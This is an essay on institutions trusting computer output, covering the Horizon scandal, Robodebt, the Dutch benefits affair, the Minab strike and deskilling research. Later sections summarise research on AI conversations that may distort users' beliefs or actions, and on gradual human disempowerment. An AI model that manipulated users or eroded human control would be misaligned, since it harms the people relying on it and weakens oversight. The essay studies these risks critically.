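Horizon kept most accounts correctly most of the time, which made the Post Office's position sound reasonable. But prosecutors pick accounts with money missing, and software errors are far more common among those than among accounts chosen at random.

Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts 12 times a year, and the software creates a serious false shortfall once in every 2,000 balances. That makes 60 false shortfalls among 120,000 balances, so the software is right 99.95% of the time. If there are also 60 thefts a year, and we ignore honest mistakes, then half of the serious shortfalls are false. In general, with *f* false shortfalls and *t* real ones, the false share is

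*f* / (*f* + *t*)

This formula doesn't include the 119,000 or so uneventful balances. An expert could truthfully tell a jury that the software almost never makes a mistake, and the shortfall would still be no better than a coin toss as evidence of theft. To get better evidence, someone would have to look at what happened in that branch.

### The presumption that computers work

English law once required more proof. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a computer-produced document out of evidence unless someone showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think misuse of the computer had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had either been working properly or had a fault that didn't affect the document. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000.

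The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had recommended the repeal because it thought section 69 served "no useful purpose", as the Law Gazette reports. People often rely on printouts from computers they don't control, and can't easily say how well those computers were working. The Commission also believed that most computer errors are either obvious or come from mistakes in data entry, but Horizon's faults were often neither obvious nor caused by such mistakes.

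Since 2000, courts have presumed under common law that a computer was working correctly at the relevant time unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If the defence shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it worked. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises the presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

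A defendant therefore only has to raise a real doubt, not prove her innocence or even that the computer failed. But she may need the records to raise that doubt, and she may not get them until she has raised it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the party who has to challenge the evidence often knows the least about the technology.

It is less clear that keeping section 69 would have saved the sub-postmasters. Courts didn't always demand much proof under it. In a 1992 shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working. Fujitsu would probably have given a similar assurance about Horizon, since its staff assured courts that the system was working. One Fujitsu witness used a stock paragraph to that effect in the lawsuit that Bates led.

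Branches used the Post Office's earlier accounting software, Capture, in the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that its program was wrong and that it relied on corrupted floppy disks, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). If he is right that the Capture convictions are unsafe, section 69's stricter rule didn't prevent them.

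The Post Office opposed the first appeal against a Capture conviction to reach the Court of Appeal. Beamish said it seemed to be still arguing that the computer can't be wrong, after spending more than £100 million defending itself over Horizon. The Post Office could oppose an appeal without arguing this, since the conviction may rest on other evidence. But in June 2026 an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026).

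### The case for keeping the presumption

Between January and April 2025, the government asked for views on the presumption. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's figures or the results of fraud-detection software, and to leave out evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. This line is hard to draw. The Ministry of Justice counts breathalyser readouts as recorded evidence, although a breathalyser calculates the alcohol level from a breath sample.

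The best argument for the presumption is that courts would struggle without it. Baroness Levitt, the minister who replied for the government in the Lords on 10 March 2026, said that prosecutors rely on some kind of computer evidence in an estimated 90% of criminal cases. Most of it is uncontroversial, such as security footage or hospital notes. If prosecutors had to prove every time that the device had worked, defence lawyers would insist on that proof, and she admitted that she had done much the same when she was a defence lawyer.

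She gave the example of a rape case that depends on messages between the accused and the complainant. The messages may have passed through an American social media company, which British police can't compel to certify that its computers were working. The trial might then be delayed or never happen, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026* (2026).

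This is a good argument against demanding proof in every case, but Baroness Chakrabarti's amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill would have demanded it only in some. The amendment would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged, or that the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge. The court would have had to be satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. Levitt replied that the amendment would still cover routine material, such as police body-camera video. That is true, but judges could have rejected most pointless challenges to such material.

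Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the sub-postmasters, argued that stricter rules are workable because other countries have them. In the debate, which Parallel Parliament also reproduces, he cited a letter from the minister saying that French courts want proof that digital evidence is sound and has not been tampered with, German courts rely only on systems that have passed formal tests, and Indian law sets strict steps for authenticating evidence. He said that none of these countries' criminal courts had stopped functioning. Levitt said the comparisons needed more work, which seems fair, since investigating judges in France gather some of the evidence that English lawyers would dispute.

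Respondents to the government's consultation disagreed about whether there was a problem. Some blamed the Horizon convictions on prosecutors who withheld evidence, not on computer errors. But the two explanations are compatible. Withholding evidence does more harm when courts presume that computers work correctly, because the defence needs that evidence to rebut the presumption.

Baroness Kidron asked how someone could challenge a system they couldn't access. Levitt answered that once a defendant raises a real issue, the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was accurate. This doesn't solve Misra's problem, which was getting the data, but the government's other proposal might. Levitt said ministers would ask the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for criminal courts, to require safeguards and fuller disclosure where computer-generated evidence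 could decide an issue. Chakrabarti then withdrew her amendment.

### What happened after the debate

On 1 May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of making someone prove in every case that a computer worked (*1 May 2026 minutes*, 2026). It approved draft rules, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate.

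The draft may be narrower than what Levitt described. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) presents it as a way to encourage compliance with conditions that are already law. One of these, in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, requires the prosecution to prove the accuracy of any information supplied by a person that a machine's statement depends on. That wouldn't have helped much at Dalmellington, where the worker entered the right amount and the software multiplied it.

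The bill became law without Chakrabarti's clause. The rules the committee made on 29 June, most of which took effect on 5 October, contain nothing on computer evidence (*The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*). More than six years after Fraser's judgment, neither Parliament nor those rules had changed the presumption discredited by the Horizon scandal.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a computer system can work exactly as intended and still produce false debts. From 2015, the government compared the earnings that welfare claimants had reported with the annual income in their tax records. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year, so the system divided that total evenly across the fortnights.

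For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, a total of A$26,000, and then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. The system would spread the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and calculate that she had earned A$1,000 in each. She would have truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the government would say she owed it money.

She could stop this by producing payslips or bank records, sometimes from several years earlier. If she had lost them, or the letter went to an old address, the government would usually treat the average as her real income and demand repayment. Before Robodebt, staff had typically asked employers for the missing details, but the government saved that work by leaving it to the claimants.

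Some claimants won their appeals. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard them, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't challenge his rulings in a higher court. The rulings weren't public, so other claimants couldn't rely on them, and the scheme continued. It ended only after a claimant, Deanna Amato, took the government to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded there that her debt had no legal basis.

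By then the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging income in this way might be unlawful. Given that warning, it is easier to believe that the system gave officials cover for a policy they wanted than that they naively trusted computers.

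### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch case did involve a system that learned from data. The tax authority paid parents an allowance for childcare in advance and checked some claims later. From 2013 it used the system to help choose which claims officials should examine. One of the system's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that officials who received a high-risk case weren't told why the system had selected it.

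The parents then had to show that their claims were correct, including that they had paid their own share of the childcare costs. Officials sometimes stopped the allowance before the parents had answered. If a form lacked a signature or a parent couldn't prove a small payment, the authority could reclaim the whole year's allowance, which could easily come to tens of thousands of euros. Many parents never learned what they had supposedly done wrong, so they didn't know which documents would clear them.

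The model was only part of the cause. Some of the best-known investigations began when officials suspected a childminding agency of fraud and then pursued all of its clients. The rule about reclaiming the whole allowance was a human interpretation of the law, which the country's highest administrative court supported until 2019. The model selected some of the families, but the process they faced would have been just as harsh if an official had picked them.

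Journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament eventually exposed the affair. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called it an "unprecedented injustice" and criticised parliament and the courts as well as officials. The Dutch cabinet resigned the following month. The data protection authority had found the tax authority's use of applicants' nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

### The strike on a school in Minab

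On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an airstrike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The US military uses Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven to help select targets. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

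The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it had published no findings by 26 November. Members of Congress had demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The US military also delayed a review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

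Some accounts blame AI more than the evidence supports. Erfan (2026) is headlined *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the article relies on Bloomberg's account of the unpublished review, which also lists old satellite images and staff cuts. If the intelligence still recorded the school as a military building, a human analyst who trusted it might have chosen the school too.

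David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, we still don't know how carefully that person checked. A commander who approves a long list of targets in a few hours may be no more able to catch a mistake than the credit officer who signs hundreds of recommendations a day.

A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a school is not being used for military purposes. The United States never ratified that treaty, but since 2023 its military manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. A commander could nominally satisfy this rule by treating a computer's recommendation as that information. The unpublished findings might show whether anyone did so in Minab.

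US Central Command responded by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The added verification allows for error, though using AI for it might look like more misplaced faith in machines. It could work if the second system uses different and newer information, but if it uses the same outdated records, it will probably produce the same result as the first.

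### Who has to find the mistake

The Post Office, the Australian government and the Dutch tax authority accused people on the basis of a computer's output and left them to collect evidence that the output was wrong. This saved work for institutions with thousands of cases, but an accused person might have to find a payslip from six years ago or pay for an expert in accounting software.

Treating computer output as beyond question also makes the computer look more accurate than it is. When a frightened sub-postmaster pays a false shortfall, the Post Office records a debt and a repayment, just as it would for a real one. The same happens when an Australian claimant pays a false debt because she can't find the payslips to disprove it. Officials who judge the system by how many people successfully challenge it will think it works well, and will see the few who complain as people trying to avoid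 paying.

Better software would have helped the sub-postmasters, but Robodebt's calculations were arithmetically correct, and a fairer Dutch model would still have sent parents to officials who reclaimed a year's allowance over a missing signature. A rule requiring the institution to prove its claim before taking anyone's money would have helped in all three cases. The children in Minab had no chance to object, so such a rule could not have protected them, and their safety depended entirely on checks inside the military.

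These cases also had human decision-makers. Judges and juries convicted the sub-postmasters, and Dutch officials reviewed the parents' files. But a person adds little protection if they assume the computer is right or have to rule against anyone who can't prove it wrong.

### How common this is

These cases are famous because the harm was enormous and somebody eventually exposed it, so we can't use them to estimate how often institutions treat computers as infallible. Many organisations use software to calculate tax, wages and bills. Many of them presumably correct a mistake when a customer points it out, but such corrections are rarely reported.

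On the other hand, the people most likely to suffer from such a rule are the least likely to expose it. The sub-postmasters needed twenty years and a group lawsuit to do so. A person with a false debt of £200 will often pay it, and an organisation that counts only successful complaints will never know about the error. So famous cases are worse than the typical mistake, but mistakes may be more common than those cases suggest.

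Researchers could better estimate how many debts or accusations are false by checking a random sample of uncontested ones against the original records. If far more are false than would be expected from the number of successful complaints, the institution has been relying on people's inability to object.

Rules that treat computer output as correct are easier to find than the mistakes made under them. Criminal courts throughout England and Wales routinely presume that a computer's output is true until someone shows otherwise, including in cases where the computer was right and nobody had reason to complain. The presumption usually does no harm, because the output is usually correct and a defendant can often challenge it with other evidence. It becomes dangerous when the software is wrong and only the accuser can discover the error.

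## Whether sound deference wears judgement away

The sub-postmasters suffered because Horizon was wrong. In *The Death of Judgment?* (2026), the law professor Thomas A. Smith writes about machines that are right more often than their users.

### How sound decisions add up

According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, he worries about the cumulative effects of repeatedly deferring to such a machine, as a preemptionist would advise. If a magistrate has software that predicts better than she does, each time she follows it the defendant gets a better decision and she misses too little practice to notice. After twenty years she may be unable to decide a case without the software, even though she was right to follow it every time.

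The loss of skill can also reinforce itself. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time and the magistrate starts out at 70%, so following it gives her 20 more correct decisions in every 100. If lack of practice lowers her own accuracy to 60%, following it gives her 30 more, so she has even more reason to defer. As long as she follows the software, 90% of her decisions are still correct, so her results don't show that her own judgement has declined.

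Smith contrasts this with an older account of dependence. In 1784 the philosopher Immanuel Kant described immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. He blamed it largely on a lack of courage, so he urged people to be braver. Smith argues that courage has little to do with it here. Urging the magistrate to think for herself means asking her to give today's defendant a worse decision so that she stays in practice for somebody else's case, and she could reasonably refuse. Smith concludes that urging people to think for themselves won't cure this kind of dependence and that the remedy has to come from the design of institutions.

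Some institutions may be making the problem worse. The San Francisco judge Curtis Karnow relays a report that China's Supreme Court requires judges to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing any departure from its suggestion. This is the one-sided demand for reasons that Smith describes, like requiring a loan officer to write a memo only when she overrides the software.

Smith says only that deference "may" erode people's capacities. Whether it does depends on how quickly skills fade and how much practice it takes to maintain them, which argument can't settle.

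### Deciding for oneself and for others

Smith distinguishes people who decide their own affairs from officials who decide for others. A retired teacher may enjoy picking her own shares even if software would pick better ones. She bears the loss, so she can decide whether the enjoyment is worth it.

A judge can't reason this way. She shouldn't give a litigant a worse ruling because she likes deciding cases, or leave cases to a machine because she is tired of deciding them. In Smith's view, what counts is the litigant's claim to a decision by an office that has to answer for it.

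He uses this to reconcile accuracy with judicial independence. The judge may rely on the machine's analysis, but she must adopt it, "not merely sign it". Adopting it presumably means she follows the reasons, agrees with them and would defend them as her own. This resembles Susienka's demand that a judge bear the moral weight of a sentence.

To adopt an analysis properly, a judge needs the capacities that deference may erode. After twenty years of following the software, she might read its reasoning and sincerely endorse it, even though she could no longer spot a flaw in it. An observer would struggle to tell this from merely signing it. And if the claim belongs to the litigant, he could presumably waive it for a quicker or more accurate decision. The case for keeping up judges' skills would then rest on the litigants who don't waive it.

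Smith also warns that software that prepares the record may determine which questions the judge considers, and that reviewing outcomes can't detect this. Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for unpaid rent. The software condenses 200 pages into a two-page summary that includes the tenant's three missed payments but omits her letter about a collapsed ceiling. The judge correctly finds that she didn't pay and never asks whether she owed the full rent. A reviewer who reads the summary and the ruling will see no mistake.

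Daily Journal's *The art of judging in the era of AI* considers the objection that a forceful brief or a staff memo can narrow a judge's options just as much as AI can. It answers that people often trust the same analysis more when it comes from a machine, citing the experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore. Other experiments didn't find this preference, so the evidence for that answer is shaky. A better answer is that opposing lawyers each have a reason to mention what the other leaves out, and one clerk's blind spots affect only the cases that clerk works on. Software that prepares the record for every court in a country could omit the same kind of letter everywhere.

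### The operator with nothing to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how lost practice becomes dangerous. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers there automated whatever they could and left a human operator to watch the automatic controls and take over if they failed.

Taking over from an automatic system requires skill. An experienced operator changes a setting with a few small movements, and the process settles smoothly at its new level, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years watching the system may control the process like a beginner. They also take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

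The operator's knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge asks readers to think of a school subject they passed an exam in and haven't thought about since. When the operator has to step in during an emergency, he also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but he has no time to do so.

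Watching the system doesn't keep the operator ready. Even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make the operator write readings in a log, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

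Bainbridge thought even an attentive operator had "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than he does. If he disagrees with it, he has little basis for preferring his own answer.

Operators get less practice as machines become more reliable. An operator who has to take over once a week can use his skills about 50 times a year, while one who takes over every five years can use them only eight times in a forty-year career. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practise on simulators, though simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen.

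In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little training in flying by hand at that altitude. They pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Still, flying has become much safer over the decades as autopilots have taken over more of it, so the crash is a reason to keep autopilots and train pilots better.

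Unlike a pilot, the magistrate usually has time to look things up or ask a colleague, so rusty skills matter less. But she also gets no alarm when a risk score is wrong, so she needs her skills even to realise that she should take over.

### People who lost their AI after a few minutes

Deskilling means losing an ability by leaving its exercise to a machine. To measure it, researchers need to know how well people do without AI after a period of using it, and how well the same people would have done by then if they had never used it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls the difference the skilling effect:

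*λ* = unaided performance after using AI − unaided performance without ever having used it

A negative *λ* means deskilling and a positive one means people learned from the AI. The paper describes the evidence for deskilling as nascent.

Experimenters can estimate *λ* by giving AI to randomly chosen people. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to solve 12 fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had a chatbot that had been given the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and set everybody three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

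Those figures exaggerate the effect. To screen out people who couldn't do fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. The rule helped to remove 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

In a second experiment with 585 people, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before providing the AI and used the results to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to six percentage points, 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

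How people used the chatbot seemed to matter a lot. In the second experiment, the 61% who mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no chatbot. Those who had one but said they didn't use it solved 89%. The groups started out about equally good, but people chose how to use the AI, and someone in a hurry might copy answers and then give up on the last problems too, especially since nobody earned more for a right answer.

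*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. When the researchers made it easier to ask a simulated AI for help, people asked more often, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Their later skill depended more on how much reasoning they had still done themselves than on how often they had asked.

Both experiments are better evidence about missed practice than about lost skill. People who copied answers for ten minutes didn't get the warm-up that others got from working through the problems. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill that someone once had. Smith's magistrate and Bainbridge's operator both start with a skill they could lose, so experienced professionals are a better test of whether deference wears judgement away.

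### Colonoscopy in Poland, Norway and Japan

The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The AI marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen, and after introducing it the clinics switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

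If these doctors lost skill, they lost it remarkably fast. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it. That would still harm patients, but it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study covered 795 examinations from before the AI arrived and 1,382 from after, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether busier doctors hurried.

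The details also don't fit well with a general loss of skill. The two clinics with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as we would expect if luck had raised their earlier rates. The five female doctors' rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

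Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, no better than the 28.4% they had managed before they had it. If the AI worked as well as it had in trials and the doctors had become worse only when working without it, the figure should have been higher than 28.4%. The patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, though Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) mentions an earlier randomised trial in which this type of AI gave no benefit.

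A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no deskilling. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

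| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the doctors lost it, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting level. Six of the 13 doctors ended up worse, five better and two about the same.

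This is less reassuring than it seems. The experienced doctors did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss from using AI. With so few doctors, the experienced group's results are also compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%.

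Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so deskilling might be temporary. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at a single Japanese centre, counts against this explanation. The centre put AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors worked with and without it over the same period, and detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline. Over three years, though, doctors may have improved for other reasons, which could again have hidden a loss of skill.

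AI can also teach. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees who practised stitching while AI showed them an expert's movements did better than other trainees in later tests without the AI. The trainees still had to make every stitch themselves, whereas a magistrate who copies a score gets no practice at judging.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. The later trial makes a large, lasting loss look less likely, at least over months. Nobody has yet followed professionals through twenty years of good AI advice, the situation that worries Smith.

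### Many deciders, one model

Even if no individual loses any skill, many people following the same good advice can cause problems. Suppose 100,000 reliable borrowers each apply to five banks. If loan officers decide independently and each wrongly refuses 10% of reliable borrowers, all five banks will refuse, on average, only one of the 100,000 (0.1⁵). If all five banks switch to one model that wrongly rejects only 5%, each bank makes half as many mistakes, but all five refuse the same 5,000 borrowers, who then can't get a loan anywhere.

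| Who decides | Wrong refusals at each bank | Reliable borrowers refused by all five, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent loan officers | 10% | 1 |
| One shared model | 5% | 5,000 |
| Two models with independent errors | 5% | 250 |
| Five models with independent errors | 5% | fewer than 1 |

Real loan officers don't make fully independent errors, since they see the same credit records and share some prejudices, so the figure of one in 100,000 is too optimistic. But the table shows that the problem is banks sharing a model, since five different models would do better than the loan officers on both counts. It is less certain that banks could get five models with different errors, because developers often train their models on similar data.

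Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that this can also hurt the organisations making the decisions. Firms can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own method.

Mistakes in advice are also harder to find when everyone follows it. The bail researchers could estimate how defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved if released only because more lenient judges had released similar people. If every judge followed the same software, nobody would release the defendants it rated as dangerous, so nobody would learn which of them were harmless. This may be partly why Smith expects the benefits of human judgement to become harder to measure as machines improve.

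People may also stop producing knowledge that others need. CFA Institute describes work by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) on "knowledge collapse", in which people rely on automated recommendations instead of developing their own understanding. For example, a doctor who works out why a treatment failed may publish what she learned. Doctors who follow good advice may each be acting sensibly, but they have less reason to investigate, so they add less to what other doctors can learn from.

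### Losing influence as well as skill

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without a sudden AI takeover. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines can do the work, a government depends less on people's cooperation, and their votes and protests may carry less weight. Each step could be reasonable for whoever takes it, since a company that keeps people in jobs machines do better will tend to lose to competitors.

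People could lose bargaining power even if they keep all their skills. A clerk who refuses to carry out an unjust order has little effect if software can carry it out instead. Oil-rich states are a rough comparison. Some of their governments need little tax from their citizens and largely ignore them, but Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy. So a government that needs people less won't necessarily ignore them, especially if its institutions were strong beforehand.

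In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for a more immediate kind of disempowerment. They used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. That potential was severe for beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations, for value judgements in about one in 2,100, and for actions in about one in 6,000. Users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others, so their approval is a poor safeguard.

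These rates are low, although they could still add up to a lot of people, and they measure potential rather than confirmed harm. They are also of little use for judging Smith's problem. Someone who asks a sensible question and follows a good answer isn't being disempowered in any single conversation, so the researchers would have had no reason to count those conversations.

AI experts don't put over-reliance among the most severe risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's reasoning and can revise their answers. The five risks the experts rated most severe were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the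 centralisation of power, and false information.

Over-reliance was also not among the five risks that experts gave a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe even with practical safeguards. They did give all 24 risks a more than 5% chance of catastrophe, meaning, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. An estimate that high for every risk is hard to interpret, and Saeri and colleagues present these figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies. Five years is also a short period for judging a harm that might take a whole career to develop.

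### Calculators and maps

Few people can still do long division in their heads or navigate a strange city with a paper map, and most of those who can't hardly miss these skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* weighs the evidence of deskilling against a large body of contrary research on earlier technologies. Losing a skill matters only if someone may need it again, and the time people save by dropping it can go into learning something more useful.

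The same reasoning can apply to medicine. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals. AI raised detection among doctors at every skill level. If the AI is always available, a patient has little reason to care what her doctor could find without it.

If the AI might not be there, we can estimate how much practice is worth. Suppose the magistrate stays at 70% accuracy if she decides ten cases in every hundred herself, and slips to 50% if she doesn't. The software is right 90% of the time, so this practice costs two correct decisions per hundred. When the software is unavailable, having practised gains her 20 per hundred. If it is unavailable for a share *u* of cases, practice pays when

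20 × *u* > 2 × (1 − *u*)

This means *u* must be above 1/11, or about 9%. Few courts would tolerate software that failed so often, so the reply looks strong here. But if a mistake during a failure does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to about 1%. The threshold would be far lower in a cockpit, and pilots can practise in a simulator without endangering passengers.

The reply also assumes that people can tell when the tool is wrong. A shopper will notice if her calculator shows £412 for groceries that cost £41, because she has kept a rough sense of number despite giving up long division. She can also check the sum on her phone. Someone who stops reading medical scans may not keep a similar sense of what a tumour looks like. Hospitals also often check their software's accuracy against expert readings, so if the experts get worse, hospitals lose a way of finding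 out that the software has too.

Shopkeepers don't owe their customers the ability to add up by hand. But if Smith is right that litigants are entitled to a decision by someone answerable for it, a judge who can no longer adopt an analysis as her own has lost something she owes them. Someone who doesn't accept that entitlement has less reason to worry about judges than about pilots.

Society doesn't need everyone to keep a skill, as long as some people do, such as the mountain rescuers who can still read maps. But those people have to teach others before they retire. CFA Institute cites 2026 research in which companies that adopted AI hired fewer junior employees. Bainbridge saw the same problem in automated plants, where the people watching the controls relied on skills they had learned by running the process by hand, which the next generation of operators would never have the chance to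 do.

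## Whether requiring a human decision-maker preserves judgement

Lawmakers have mostly responded to concerns about delegating decisions to AI by requiring a person to make the final decision, or at least to reconsider it when someone complains. This makes someone formally responsible for the decision, but it preserves judgement only if that person can still form her own view and has some reason to act on it.

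### What the law requires

The main rule in the European Union is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

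A bank could try to get around the word "solely" by paying someone to click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked about this information, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions. On that view, SCHUFA didn't have to explain the score because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

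The court held that calculating a score can itself be the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Producing such scores is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and the agency must give people meaningful information about the logic involved.

The judges seem right to have considered how lenders behaved as well as who officially decided. But they took the lenders' heavy reliance on scores as given, so the ruling doesn't settle how much reliance is too much. They also treated a lender that follows accurate scores the same as one that follows inaccurate scores, since both refuse nearly everyone with a low score. The remedy is a little awkward too, because if OQ asks SCHUFA for human intervention, its employee can correct her records, but only the bank can lend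 her the money.

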